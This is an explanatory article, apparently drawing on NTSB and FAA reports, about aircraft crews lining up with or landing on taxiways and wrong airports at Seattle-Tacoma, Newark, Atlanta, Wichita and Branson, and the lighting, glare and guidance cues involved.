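According to the NTSB's final account, reproduced in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary DCA18IA265*, the aircraft began drifting left about 2.4 miles from the runway and was soon lined up with the taxiway, 400 feet (120 metres) to the side. It was night and the weather was good. The runway's edge lights were at their lowest setting, the same level as the taxiway lights, and the captain said that all the lights blended together. Both pilots said they had asked the tower to turn up the runway lights,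 but investigators found no such call on the recording.

This crew had backup guidance, and both pilots said that the needle for their satellite approach was centred. The NTSB does not explain how the needle could be centred when the aircraft was 400 feet off course, but low sensitivity may be part of the reason. On a basic satellite approach, full deflection typically represents 0.3 nautical miles, or about 1,800 feet (560 metres), so an error of 400 feet would move the needle less than a quarter of the way to its limit. If that was the setting, the guidance was good enough for finding the airport but poor for distinguishing a runway from a nearby taxiway.

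The captain remembered starting the go-around at 500 feet (150 metres), one or two miles out. The flight recorder and radar show that the aircraft descended to 125 feet (38 metres) and was about 0.1 miles from the pavement when it began to climb. As at San Francisco, the crew remembered reacting much higher than they had.

The NTSB accepted that the dim lights might have delayed recognition of the error, but concluded that enough cues were available for an earlier go-around, including the four aircraft on the taxiway. That last cue may be unreliable, because at San Francisco the lights of four waiting airliners had helped make a taxiway look like a runway.

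## Taxiway T at Seattle-Tacoma

Between December 1999 and January 2005, at least eight crews approaching Seattle-Tacoma International Airport in daylight lined up with Taxiway T, which pilots call Tango, when they had clearance for the runway beside it. Three of them landed on the taxiway. The taxiway stayed much the same during those years while the airport tried one warning after another, which makes this case closer to an experiment than San Francisco or Philadelphia. Those were single events, from which it is hard to tell which feature of the scene did most to mislead the crew.

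### Three similar strips

The taxiway opened at its full length in October 1999, in preparation for a third runway further west. *Identification Techniques to Reduce Confusion Between Taxiways and Adjacent Runways* (FAA researchers Patterson and Frierson, 2007) gives most of the dimensions below. The taxiway's length is from AVweb.

| Surface, left to right for a pilot arriving from the north | Width | Width with shoulders | Length | Material |
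|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway 16L | 150 ft (46 m) | 250 ft (76 m) | 11,901 ft (3,627 m) | Dark asphalt |
| Runway 16R, now 16C | 150 ft (46 m) | 200 ft (61 m) | 9,426 ft (2,873 m) | Concrete |
| Taxiway T | 100 ft (30 m) | 180 ft (55 m) | About 9,500 ft (2,900 m) | New, pale concrete with grey asphalt shoulders |

From a distance, the taxiway's shoulders blended with its concrete, so it looked only 10% narrower than the runway next to it. In Bougacha and colleagues' sample camera picture, the taxiway would be about 8 pixels wide at 6 kilometres and the runway about 9. The taxiway's northern end was also square, like a runway's, and level with the ends of both runways.

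Measured between centrelines, Taxiway T is 600 feet (183 metres) from the old runway 16R, which is 800 feet (244 metres) from runway 16L. *Pilots Mistake Taxiway for Runway at Sea-Tac* (2005), a Seattle Times article reprinted by AviationPros, gives these distances as 400 and 600 feet, which are roughly the gaps between the paved edges.

The third runway opened in 2008 on the far side of the taxiway. It became 16R and the old 16R became 16C, so the taxiway now lies between 16C and 16R. Reports from before and after 2008 therefore use different names for the same runway. The taxiway was called C, or Charlie, until about 2003.

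### Brightness as a false cue

An Alaska Airlines captain told the Seattle Times that pilots 15 or 20 miles away picked out the taxiway first because its concrete was newer and brighter. Another pilot said the black asphalt of 16L blended in with the aircraft parking area.

Brightness could therefore mislead a crew by drawing attention to the taxiway and making the left-hand runway easy to overlook. A pilot who saw only the two pale strips and wanted the right-hand runway would choose the taxiway. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) suggests a similar mistake based on lighting. Runway 16R had approach lights at the time and 16L did not, so a crew might take 16R for 16L and the taxiway for 16R. Either way, the crew ends up one strip too far to the right, as at San Francisco. The crews' accounts from those years do not mention counting strips, so this explanation is only plausible.

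### Low sun and wet pavement

Crews made all the recorded mistakes between December and March, while approaching from the north. The runways point almost exactly south, so at midday in late December the sun is nearly straight ahead of a landing pilot and only about 19 degrees above the horizon.

Rain makes the glare worse. Some of the sunlight bounces off the water without reaching the pavement, so white paint, yellow paint and bare concrete can all look equally bright. *Wrong Surface Landings* (Cardosi, 2019), a US Department of Transportation presentation, includes a description of the runways and taxiway as "three sheets of aluminum foil". Crews tended to make the mistakes when they came out of cloud after a shower and switched to flying by eye.

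Low sun can cause the same error at other airports. On 13 June 2025, a pilot approaching Launceston, Australia, in clear weather lined up with a taxiway parallel to runway 32L. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Sun glare contributed to PC-12 aligning to land on taxiway at Launceston* (2025) reports that the sun was low and 10 degrees left of the runway heading. The aircraft was at a height of about 45 feet (14 metres) when it passed 15 metres behind a holding point where a small Cessna was waiting. The pilot later said they had not known the Cessna was there.

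### The cases from 1999 to 2005

Plane crash map's *C-GTAQ accident description* reproduces an NTSB report that describes the first six events in this table.

| Date | Flight | Light and pavement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | Boeing 737-800 | Clear, intense glare | Sidestepped to the runway |
| 2 December 2000 | Harbor Air Cessna 208 | Broken cloud | Landed on the taxiway |
| 14 March 2003 | American Airlines MD-80 | Wet, glare | Landed on the taxiway |
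| 10 January 2004 | Alaska Airlines 737-400 | Overcast, no glare | Went around from about 300 ft (90 m) |
| 19 January 2004 | Air Canada Jazz Dash 8 | Dry, with shadow and glare | Landed on the taxiway |
| 24 February 2004 | Southwest 737-300 | Wet, glare | Sidestepped to the runway |
| 30 January 2005 | Southwest 737-300 | Wet and slightly shiny | Went around from 250 ft (75 m) |

The NTSB's *Landing on taxiway, Boeing 737-3H4, January 30, 2005* (2005) counts the last of these as the eighth known event. The event missing from the table may involve a Boeing 757 that was just ahead of the 737-800 in December 1999. AviationPros reports that the 757's pilot made the same mistake but that nobody formally documented it.

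Glare was a factor in most of these events, but crews also mistook the taxiway for the runway without it. On 10 January 2004 an FAA inspector riding in the cockpit saw no glare or reflections, yet the crew stayed lined up with the taxiway until the inspector pointed out the error. The Southwest crew of January 2005 thought the taxiway's shape, size and colour had misled them more than the wet surface had.

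The American Airlines flight is the clearest evidence of how the view outside could lead pilots to depart from good guidance. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on that landing, the crew followed the localizer for 16R until the aircraft came out of cloud at about 3,500 feet (1,070 metres), four or five miles from the runway. At about that point, it began to drift steadily right of the localizer course, toward the taxiway. Neither pilot knew they had landed on a taxiway until the tower told them.

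### X markers, lights and warnings

The airport's first countermeasure, in May 2000, was an X about 12 feet (3.7 metres) across on the ground off the taxiway's northern end. If the X lay flat, foreshortening would have kept a pilot on a 3-degree descent from recognising it until about 130 metres away, by the rough estimate used earlier for runway numbers. The Harbor Air crew landed on the taxiway seven months after the X was added. The government put a warning about the taxiway in its airport directory in January 2001, but the American Airlines crew landed there in 2003 without noticing the X.

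The winter of 2001–02 has no recorded event. This is weak evidence that the X or the warning helped, because at the average of about one event per winter, roughly one winter in three would pass without an event by chance.

In May 2003 the airport installed a bright yellow X, 24 feet (7.3 metres) wide, about 80 feet (24 metres) from the end of the taxiway. It also kept the centreline lights of runway 16R on day and night and added a warning to the recorded airport information that pilots hear before landing. The next winter was the worst, with three events in less than seven weeks. The Air Canada Jazz captain knew about the X but flew over it without noticing. One week after that landing, the airport placed a lighted X in front of the yellow one.

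The third incident that winter involved a Southwest 737 on 24 February 2004. The first officer turned right over Elliott Bay and lined up with the taxiway. The ILS was out of service, so the crew had no localizer to check. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on this event says that the first officer did notice the yellow X about one mile from the end of the taxiway and sidestepped to 16R from about 600 feet (180 metres). He did not recall the lighted X nearby. He eventually made out the runway's markings, but because of the glare he never clearly saw any marking that identified the taxiway.

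The captain correctly identified the runway shortly after the turn, and the first officer initially seemed to be lining up with it. The captain then began explaining how he wanted the first officer to slow down after landing, and did not notice the error until the aircraft turned back toward the runway. He knew of a printed warning about the taxiway, but the crew had not discussed it.

In late 2004 the airport added runway end identifier lights, a synchronised pair of flashing lights beside the threshold. They were on for both runways when the Southwest crew lined up with the taxiway in January 2005, but neither pilot saw them. An FAA manager called the lights "very disappointing". They shine in one direction and are hard to see from off to one side, so they were least useful to crews lined up with the taxiway.

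That crew also recovered because it saw the yellow X. The first officer recalled noticing it at about 500 feet (150 metres), but the flight recorder shows that the go-around began at 250 feet. At a normal rate of descent, those heights are about 20 seconds apart. Either the crew took that long to act, or the first officer remembered seeing the X from higher up than he did. The crews at San Francisco and Philadelphia had also overestimated their heights.

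Four crews lined up with the taxiway after the larger X went up, and two of them recovered because they saw the X. It was therefore useful as a last defence, but it did not prevent the initial mistake. The Air Canada Jazz captain and both Southwest crews lined up with the taxiway even though they already knew something about the problem.

The FAA later persuaded chart publishers to print warnings, and the airport installed flashing approach lights, which Cardosi considers better than the runway end lights. In a March 2005 survey of 54 airline pilots, only 7% thought the flashing lights were ineffective, and 5% said the same of the recorded warning. The survey measured pilots' opinions, not whether they lined up correctly.

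By November 2005 the airport's operations manager believed the problem was fixed. The next landing on the taxiway did not come until December 2015. If landings had continued at the earlier rate of three in six winters, the chance of none in the following ten winters would have been below 1%. Something probably did improve, but it is unclear what. The new lights, the chart warnings and the third runway may each have helped, and the concrete may have darkened with age.

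### The dispute over paint

In June 2004 the NTSB asked the FAA to let the airport paint a large word such as "TAXIWAY" across the taxiway, repeated along the first half of its length. A wavy line would cover the normal centreline between the words. FAA standards did not include either marking.

The board's main evidence came from Palm Springs, California, which opened a second parallel runway in 1991. Pilots then began mistakenly landing on taxiway C, and had done so almost 20 times by 1995. The airport tried larger runway numbers, wider centrelines and the word "TAXIWAY" painted 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) down the pavement, but these brought only some improvement. In 1995 it painted "TAXI" in the area that pilots had mistaken for the touchdown zone, repeated the word 1,000 feet (300 metres) further on and added wavy lines. Taxiway landings became less frequent, and as of 2004 there had been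 none for four years.

The NTSB also cited Las Vegas, where five aircraft landed on a taxiway within two weeks of a new runway opening in 1997. While the airport arranged to paint the taxiway, about one aircraft a day lined up with it. The landings stopped after the airport painted "TAXI ONLY" and a wavy centreline. At Tucson, Arizona, painted wording alone reduced taxiway landings, and the problem seemed to end after the airport added a wavy line in 1997.

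An appendix to Patterson and Frierson's study weakens this evidence. It lists five taxiway landings at Palm Springs from 1996 to 2007, all after the new paint, and three at Tucson after 1997. The appendix does not identify the taxiways, so some of these landings may have been on other taxiways. Palm Beach, Florida, painted "TAXIWAY" on its troublesome taxiway in March 2006, without a wavy line. The appendix lists 16 more events there by the end of July 2007.

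The FAA's main objection was that paint would be invisible on wet, shiny pavement. In February 2005 researchers put samples of several coatings on the taxiway's shoulder at Seattle, and the glare hid them as thoroughly as it hid ordinary paint. The NTSB replied that the test used small strips on dark asphalt rather than large markings on bright concrete, and that nobody had tried the wavy line.

Officials also argued that painted words work best where pilots fly past the airport before turning to land. At Seattle most crews approach straight in and choose a strip while still miles away. In tests at Lincoln, Nebraska, in 2006, observers in the air could see "TAXI ONLY" from 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) and a wavy line from only 1.6 nautical miles (3 kilometres). The line crosses the pavement almost at right angles to the pilot's view, so perspective makes it look very thin.

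These are good reasons to doubt that paint would stop crews from lining up with the taxiway, but weaker reasons to reject it as a last defence. An airliner takes about 50 seconds to fly 2 nautical miles, and the Southwest crew of February 2004 corrected the mistake after noticing the X from about 1 nautical mile away. There was no glare to hide paint from the Alaska Airlines crew in January 2004. The NTSB's probable cause for the January 2005 event, which Aviation Safety Network reproduces, lists as a factor the failure of the airport and the local FAA inspector to have the taxiway marked.

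The FAA preferred other measures, and in February 2006 its researchers flew nine approaches toward taxiway T to test several of them. They saw a lighted X from about 4.5 nautical miles (8.3 kilometres) and orange and white artificial turf from almost 5 (9.3 kilometres). Green turf blended with the grass, so it could make the taxiway look narrower or hide its square end. But the sky was clear that day, so these distances may not hold in the glare that had troubled crews. Training images for a learned detector would have the same gap if they included no wet runways under a low sun.

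The researchers concluded that squared-off ends were the most common factor in taxiway landings and advised airports not to build taxiways that look like runways. But the FAA did not expect such measures to prevent every case. It wrote in an engineering brief that some recent taxiway landings "defy all logic", as quoted in AIN's *Sometimes nothing helps* (2007).

### Alaska Airlines flight 27

On 19 December 2015, a Boeing 737 arriving from Chicago with 153 people on board landed on taxiway T at 8:31 a.m. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the landing says the crew had clearance for an ILS approach to the new runway 16R. When they were just under 5 miles from the runway, the controller offered them 16C, and they accepted.

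A crew sidestepping from 16R to 16C moves left and comes to the taxiway before the runway. Runways 16C and 16R and the taxiway were wet and reflecting the sun, but 16L was in shadow and hard to see, which left three bright strips with the taxiway in the middle. The captain later suggested that 16C could look like the left runway and the taxiway like the middle one. If so, the shadow had the same effect as the switched-off lights at San Francisco.

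KIRO 7 reported that the airport had repaved one of its runways a few days earlier and that the new surface did not have the usual black tyre marks. If that runway was 16C, it was also missing this cue and would have looked less like a runway than usual.

The first officer had retuned the captain's ILS to 16C. It showed the aircraft at the correct height but off to one side, which puzzled him. He mentioned it casually but did not pursue it, because the aircraft was lined up with what both pilots thought was the runway. The correct height did not rule out an approach to the taxiway, since an aircraft descending toward the taxiway can be at the right height for the runway beside it.

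If the aircraft was already lined up with the taxiway 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) from the runway, the needle would have been about halfway to its limit at that point with a standard localizer. It would have stayed at the limit for roughly the last 1.2 nautical miles (2.2 kilometres), or 30 seconds. The San Francisco crew had forgotten to tune the localizer, but at Seattle it was working and the first officer had noticed what it showed.

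The FAA still prints a warning about taxiway T with its charts. The *Seattle-Tacoma Intl Airport Alert Notice* valid from 9 July to 6 August 2026 says pilots have mistaken the taxiway for runway 16C when the runway was wet and the sun was low. It recommends that crews changing from an instrument procedure to a visual approach follow the localizer until they have visually verified the runway environment. The American Airlines crew in 2003 and the Alaska Airlines crew in 2015 both thought they could see the runway, so they might have stopped following the localizer even if they had obeyed this advice.

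## Night landings on taxiways at Newark and Atlanta

Two airline crews landed on taxiways at night with 10 miles (16 kilometres) of visibility, one at Newark in 2006 and one at Atlanta in 2009. Nobody was hurt in either landing. Colour should be a better guide at night than it was at Seattle, where glare often hid the colours of the paint, because runway lights are mostly white and taxiway lights are green or blue.

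The table describes the surfaces as they were on the nights of the landings. Its details come from the NTSB report on Newark, the NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* on Atlanta, and Rosenkrans's *Blue Edge Lights* (2011), a magazine article about the Atlanta landing.

| | Newark runway 29 | Newark taxiway Z | Atlanta runway 27R | Atlanta taxiway M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 150 ft (46 m) | 75 ft (23 m) | 150 ft (46 m) | 75 ft (23 m) |
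| Material | Asphalt | Concrete | Concrete | Concrete |
| Edge lights | White, step 1 of 5 | None, only blue reflectors | White, step 1 of 5 | Blue, at maximum |
| Centreline lights | White, step not given | Green, step 3 of 5 | White, step 1 of 5 | Green, with yellow at the near end, step 2 of 5 |
| Flashing lights at the threshold | On | None | None | None |
| Approach lights | None listed | None | Off | None |
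| PAPI | On the right | None | On the right | None |

The steps are unevenly spaced brightness settings. *UFC 3-535-01* (2005), a US military standard for airfield lighting, sets step 1 at 0.16% of a lamp's full brightness, step 2 at 0.8%, step 3 at 4% and step 5 at 100%.

### Continental 1883 at Newark

On 28 October 2006, a Continental Airlines Boeing 757 with 154 people on board was arriving from Orlando. Controllers told the crew to begin an ILS approach to runway 22L and then circle to runway 29, which had no ILS. Circling meant turning away from 22L and lining up with 29 by eye. The first officer was flying and had never made an approach to runway 29.

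The aircraft landed on taxiway Z at 18:31. The NTSB gives sunset as 18:26, but the sun sets at Newark about half an hour earlier in late October, so 18:26 was probably the end of civil twilight. The flight recorder shows the aircraft settling on roughly the runway's heading 41 seconds before touchdown, when it was already below 400 feet (120 metres).

The crew noticed the PAPI first and believed it was to the left of their runway, the normal position according to the FAA's *Aeronautical Lighting and Other Airport Visual Aids*. At runway 29 the PAPI is on the right, between the runway and taxiway Z, so a pilot who expects the runway to be just to the right of the PAPI will find the taxiway instead. The airport's chart pages showed the correct position.

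The crew saw green lights but took them for the lights of a high-speed exit further down the runway. They also thought they could see runway centreline lights. The green lights therefore didn't alert them to the mistake, because they had an explanation that fitted the runway they expected. A rain shower briefly reduced their view below 300 feet (90 metres). The captain recognised the taxiway only after touchdown, as the first officer was deploying the thrust reversers.

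The tower did not notice either. The crew reported that they were clear of the runway and on taxiway Z, and the controller gave them further taxi instructions. The tower learned of the landing eight minutes after it happened, from an airport employee whose office faced the taxiway.

Investigators later flew the same approach with the lights at the same settings. Taxiway Z looked slightly brighter than the runway, but they could clearly see the difference in colour, the PAPI and the flashing lights at the runway threshold. This shows that the cues were available, but it is weaker evidence that the crew should have found them easy to use, because the investigators knew which strip was the runway and were looking for differences.

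### Six correct landings

Six other aircraft made the same approach within 10 minutes of the 757 and landed on the runway. Their landings are good evidence that the scene did not fool most crews, but little evidence of whether it was misleading.

The six correct landings are compatible with an error rate as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). Even if one crew in ten had chosen the taxiway, six correct landings in a row would have had a 53% chance. A scene can also be dangerous at a much lower error rate. If the view at Newark made a wrong-surface event a thousand times more likely than the earlier estimate of one per 95,000 US landings, about one crew in 95 would make the error, and six crews in a row would avoid it 94% of the time.

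A crew can also land correctly even if they find the view unclear. The Delta crew that landed at San Francisco just before Air Canada 759 had doubts too. The NTSB's report on Newark includes no accounts from the six crews.

The NTSB concluded that the Continental crew had mistaken the taxiway for the runway and that the night lighting conditions had contributed. The airport and the FAA then raised the lights of runway 29 to step 3 and lowered those of taxiway Z to step 2. By the military standard's figures, this made the runway lights 25 times brighter and the taxiway lights one-fifth as bright. The FAA also approved a new arrival procedure for Continental to give its crews more precise guidance toward runway 29.

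### Delta 60 at Atlanta

On 19 October 2009, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 from Rio de Janeiro reached Atlanta at about 6 a.m., more than an hour before dawn. One of its three pilots had fallen ill during the flight, and the other two had flown all night without their usual rest breaks. The captain had been awake for more than 22 hours and the first officer for at least 14. During the approach briefing, the captain named exhaustion as the highest threat, but the crew did not discuss how to manage it.

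The crew prepared for runway 27L, then for 26R when a controller assigned it, and then for 27L again. Because of the medical emergency on board, the tower controller offered them 27R, which was closer to the terminal, when they were about 5 nautical miles (10 kilometres) out. They accepted, and according to Rosenkrans they landed 1 minute and 40 seconds later on taxiway M, which was empty and 200 feet (61 metres) north of the runway.

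Runway 27R usually handled departures. Its approach lights were off because of construction work, and the tower would have needed about 20 minutes to get someone to turn them on. The localizer was off too, and the aircraft was too close for controllers to turn it on in time. The crew knew none of this. The first officer spent the final approach trying to tune an ILS that was not transmitting, so the crew had neither an instrument check nor a second pilot watching the runway.

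The captain said he turned toward "the next brightest set of lights" and then concentrated on the PAPI, only glancing at the centreline lights to check his alignment. As at Newark, the PAPI was between the runway and the taxiway. Its position is a plausible factor in both landings, especially at Newark, where the crew described the mistake themselves, but the NTSB does not list it as a factor in either.

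The captain remembered realising after touchdown that the edge lights were blue, but on the cockpit voice recording he first mentions the taxiway about four seconds before touchdown.

### How the taxiway became the brighter strip

The tower's lighting panel could set the edge lights of taxiway M only to maximum or off. Selecting step 1 for the centreline lights produced step 2, and the panel did not display the true brightness. The tower supervisor believed that the edge lights were at step 1. FAA documents were inconsistent about whether some taxiway lights should be at step 1 or step 3 on a clear night, but none specified the maximum.

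The taxiway's edge lights were therefore at full power, while the runway's lights were at about one six-hundredth of their full power. The difference in actual brightness was much smaller, because runway lamps are more powerful, but it still made the runway harder to identify. Delta provided a 767 and a crew for four night evaluation approaches. With the lights set as they had been for flight 60, the people on board could not identify the runway's centreline lights from the point where that flight's crew had been offered 27R. The taxiway's centreline lights were more prominent, and one observer noted that the taxiway "appeared to be the runway".

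Three other features of the taxiway added to the resemblance:

- Illuminated signs along both sides looked white from the air and could pass for runway edge lights. On final approach they were easier to see than the real ones.
- The edge lights at the near end were LEDs. FAA staff told investigators that in clear air people perceive LEDs as brighter than incandescent lamps of the same measured intensity. The lights on the wrong runway at Nice were also LEDs.
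- The centreline lights on the first 1,700 feet (520 metres) alternated between green and yellow, a pattern that warns taxiing pilots that they are in an area where an aircraft could disturb the ILS signal. From the air it looked like a runway centreline.

The observers could not see that the edge lights were blue until they were about 500 feet (150 metres) above the ground. An airliner on a normal descent reaches that height about 40 seconds before touchdown. The colour of the edge lights could not have helped the Delta crew for the first minute after they accepted the new runway, and after that the captain was looking mainly at the PAPI.

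These observations are stronger evidence than those at Newark. The observers at Atlanta also knew which strip was the runway, but the taxiway still stood out more than it did. With either the approach lights or the ILS for 27R, they could clearly tell when the aircraft was not lined up with the runway.

The NTSB nonetheless gave fatigue as the reason the crew failed to identify the runway. It listed the late change, the missing approach lights and ILS, and the taxiway's signs and mixed lamps as contributing factors. The evaluation flights suggest that the view could mislead rested pilots too, at least from a distance, but they cannot show whether a rested crew would have gone on to land.

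### The recommendations of 2011

The tower controller looked for the aircraft and checked a radar-based display, but did not notice the error until after the landing. From the tower, the runway and taxiway appeared close together and at an angle, and the aircraft's lights blended with the city's. The display showed the 767 lined up with runway 27R because its software accounted only for runways.

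In a March 2011 letter, the NTSB made four recommendations to the FAA. Two were to find out whether the tower system could detect taxiway landings and to modify the system where it could. The manufacturer had estimated that a modified system at Atlanta might give 15 seconds' warning. The FAA refused at first, arguing that the change would weaken the system's warnings of runway collisions, but later adapted the system, as AJOT's *FAA Takes Advice It Had Rejected So Jets Don’t Miss Runways* (2017) reports.

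The other two recommendations concerned lighting panels. The NTSB wanted tower managers to check every year that the preset brightness levels met FAA requirements, and airports to tell the managers about any non-standard settings. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) included the annual check, almost in the NTSB's words.

### Delta 2196 at Atlanta, 2017

On 29 November 2017, another Delta crew at Atlanta lined up with a taxiway, this time at 11:06 a.m. The Boeing 737 had clearance for an ILS approach to runway 9R. There was no late change of runway, the ILS was working, and the NTSB found that both pilots were probably well rested.

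The weather was much worse than in 2009, with fog, visibility of an eighth of a mile (200 metres) and a cloud base of 300 feet (90 metres). About 3.5 miles from the runway, the first officer switched off the autopilot to practise flying by hand, although Delta's manual called for the autopilot in such low visibility. When the aircraft drifted right of the localizer course, he corrected left, crossed the course and kept going until the aircraft was in line with taxiway N, about 650 feet (200 metres) left of the runway.

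The captain called for a go-around at 120 feet (37 metres). The aircraft sank to about 50 feet (15 metres) above the taxiway before it climbed. Another Delta jet was taxiing there, and the two came within 286 feet (87 metres) horizontally and 257 feet (78 metres) vertically. The controller also ordered a go-around, about three seconds after the crew pressed the switch to begin one.

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the crew mistook the taxiway for the runway. They seem to have ended up there through poor flying and slow monitoring, while the localizer pointer was at the end of its scale. As at Seattle in 2015, a working ILS did not keep the crew on course. A count of wrong-surface events can therefore include landings that no confuser caused.

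### Brightness, approach lights and late changes

The two night landings had different lighting problems. At Atlanta the taxiway lights were too bright because a panel was poorly configured, which an annual check should catch. At Newark the lights that Continental 1883's crew saw may have been set exactly as the rules required, in which case a check against those rules would find no fault. The FAA's *Section 4. Airport Lighting*, part of its current order for controllers, still calls for step 1 on high-intensity runway lights and step 3 on five-step taxiway lights on a clear night, unless local instructions differ or a pilot requests another setting.

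Approach lights would probably have helped the Delta 60 crew more than dimmer taxiway lights, because nothing on a taxiway resembles approach lights. Similarly, in June 1988, the crew of an Airbus A300 came out of cloud at night near Perth, Australia, and could not identify runway 03, which had no approach lights. Other lights on the ground had confused them, according to the ATSB's *Safety Action*. But approach lights help only if the crew connects them with the right runway, and the Air Canada captain at San Francisco did not.

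The late change at Atlanta left no time for a briefing and kept the first officer busy with the radio. A late sidestep also preceded the Alaska Airlines landing at Seattle. At Newark, controllers told the crew to circle while the aircraft was still at 8,000 or 9,000 feet (2,400 to 2,700 metres), and the crew briefed the approach, but they did not get a straight view of the runway until late.

It is harder to say how much a late change raises the risk. Rosenkrans reports that Atlanta had only a few sidesteps a day, but even three a day would be about 1,100 a year, nearly all of them presumably uneventful. The pilots' union wanted controllers who offer a last-minute change to tell the crew about any lights or navigation aids that are out of service on the new runway, but it did not propose banning sidesteps. Atlanta's tower began doing this for approach lights and the ILS after the incident.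 That message would have given the captain of Delta 60 reason not to expect 27R to be the brightest strip ahead.

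## The Dreamlifter at Jabara and other wrong-airport landings

On the night of 20 November 2013 (21 November UTC), a Boeing 747 cleared to land at McConnell Air Force Base in Wichita, Kansas, landed instead at Colonel James Jabara Airport, 9 miles (14 kilometres) short of its destination. The aircraft was a Dreamlifter, a 747 enlarged to carry aircraft parts, and Atlas Air operated it for Boeing. Jabara's runway is 6,101 feet (1,860 metres) long, about half the length of McConnell's, which is 12,000 feet (3,658 metres). Neither pilot was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

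At San Francisco, Seattle, Newark and Atlanta, the wrong surface was a few hundred feet to one side of the right one, so a working localizer could reveal the mistake. Jabara is almost in line with McConnell, so the error in approaching the wrong airport is mainly one of distance, which a localizer does not show.

### Two minutes to touchdown

According to the NTSB's final report, the crew planned a visual approach to McConnell's runway 19L, with a satellite-guided approach as backup. At 21:18:45 a controller told them to contact the McConnell tower. The aircraft was then at 3,900 feet (1,190 metres), 12 miles from McConnell and 4.6 from Jabara. These must be nautical miles, because the aircraft covered the 4.6 miles in 113 seconds.

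The tower cleared the flight to land at 21:19:05. Both pilots saw a well-lit runway about where they expected McConnell to be. The captain switched off the autopilot, abandoned the satellite approach and descended toward the lights. The aircraft touched down at 21:20:38. About a minute later the McConnell controller, who had not noticed the landing, told the crew to check that their wheels were down. The crew at first thought they had landed at Beech Factory, a third airport.

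The captain had said in his briefing that runway 19L was hard to see unless its lights were bright, so he was looking for a bright runway. Goyer argues in *747 Lands at Too Short Runway* that the crew missed two differences, McConnell's more advanced lighting and its beacon, which flashes in a different pattern from a civil airport's. His point about the beacon is fair, but the other lights were less distinctive, because Jabara's runway 18 also had approach lights with sequenced flashers and both runways had a four-light PAPI on the left.

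McConnell has two parallel runways and Jabara has only one, which could have been another clue. But both pilots knew that one of the McConnell runways was closed that night, so they may have expected to see a single lit runway, as at Jabara. The NTSB does not discuss this or report whether the closed runway was dark, so it is only a plausible factor.

Landing at Jabara from that height and distance also required a steeper descent than usual, averaging about 5 degrees instead of 3. But the captain had been too high on all three of his previous approaches to McConnell and expected to be high again, so he had an explanation for the steep descent.

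The pilots could have used the cockpit instruments to correct the mistake, but neither checked the approach guidance after the tower cleared them to land. The captain had set his map to a range of 5 nautical miles, too short to show McConnell. The closer the aircraft came to landing, the more strongly McConnell's absence from the map suggested a mistake, because the destination should have appeared well before then. The first officer's main flight display had begun to malfunction about ten minutes earlier, and he had to compare it with the captain's.

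Atlas Air's guide to McConnell warned about the three nearby airports and told crews to stay above 3,000 feet (914 metres) until they were west of Beech Factory. The captain recalled mentioning the warning in the briefing, but the first officer did not recall hearing the warning or the altitude instruction.

### The altitude warning

Minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) software alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low. Far from an airport, it compares the aircraft's altitude with a model of the terrain. Near the destination, aircraft descend to the ground on purpose, so the software instead compares the flight with the normal path of a landing aircraft.

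The software inferred an aircraft's destination from its path, so it could not detect when that path led to the wrong airport. Lynch (2015) explains in *NTSB Urges ATC Changes To Avoid Wrong Airport Landings* that the software automatically treated any aircraft inside an airport's designated area as an arrival there. When the 747 descended toward Jabara, the software applied the rules for landing at Jabara and gave no alert. The flight plan still listed McConnell, but the software did not use it for this check.

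The NTSB estimated that the tower controller had less than a minute to notice the early descent. Under the general terrain rule in the mid-2000s, the software issued an alert if it predicted that an aircraft would be within 300 feet of the local minimum altitude in the next 30 seconds. At the 747's average descent rate of about 1,300 feet a minute, such an alert would have come 40 seconds or more before touchdown. That is probably enough time for a go-around, but only if the controller passed on the warning at once.

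The landing could have ended worse. A Dreamlifter at its maximum landing weight needs 7,000 feet (2,134 metres) of runway, according to a figure quoted in MPR News' *How planes land at wrong airports*, and Jabara's runway is 900 feet shorter than that. The aircraft took off the next day with runway to spare.

### Why a picture does not give size and distance

A runway's apparent width, to a pilot or a camera, depends on its true width divided by its distance. Jabara's runway is 100 feet (30 metres) wide, so it spanned about 0.20 degrees from 4.6 nautical miles away. A runway about 260 feet (80 metres) wide would span the same angle from 12 nautical miles, so the two could not be told apart from the picture alone.

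If the runway's length and width, its distance and the aircraft's height all double, the picture stays the same. A pilot or a camera system therefore needs at least one real measurement from outside the picture to recover the distance.

The runway's true width is one candidate, but it works only if the runway in view is the expected one. If McConnell's runway is 150 feet (46 metres) wide, a common width for large runways, it would have spanned 0.12 degrees from 12 nautical miles away. Jabara's runway would then have looked about 1.7 times as wide as the crew should have expected. A pilot who assumed a width of 150 feet and could measure the angle would have placed Jabara's runway about 7 nautical miles away, which is wrong for both airports.

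Height is a better choice, because the altimeter does not depend on which runway is in view. If the runway is an angle *θ* below the horizon and the aircraft is at height *h* above it, the distance is

*d* = *h* / tan *θ*.

The 747 was about 2,500 feet (760 metres) above both airports, which put Jabara's runway about 5 degrees below the horizon and McConnell's only about 2. That is a large difference, but a pilot has to judge it against a horizon that may be hard to see at night. The angle is also easy to misread, because a runway well below the horizon can mean either that the aircraft is close or that it is too high for the expected distance, and the captain already expected to be too high.

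A camera system could make this calculation from its measured height and orientation, but it would also need the runway's elevation, which can differ between neighbouring airports.

### Southwest 4013 near Branson

Less than two months later, on the night of 12 January 2014, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 with 131 people on board landed at the wrong airport in Branson, Missouri. The crew had clearance for the 7,140-foot (2,176-metre) runway 14 at Branson Airport but landed on the 3,738-foot (1,139-metre) runway 12 at M. Graham Clark Downtown Airport, 6 miles (10 kilometres) to the north.

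This crew had prepared better than the one at Wichita. The NTSB reports that they had loaded the satellite approach and drawn rings on their maps at 5 and 10 miles from the correct airport. They compared the maps with the lights outside, but stopped checking the maps once they thought they could see the airport, and landed about six minutes later.

The controller's directions also fit Downtown better than Branson Airport. He told the pilots that the airport was at their 11 o'clock and 15 miles away, but Branson was at their 10 o'clock and almost 20 miles away. He did not mention Downtown, although FAA rules required controllers to point out a nearby airport that could cause confusion. The NTSB listed his error as a contributing factor.

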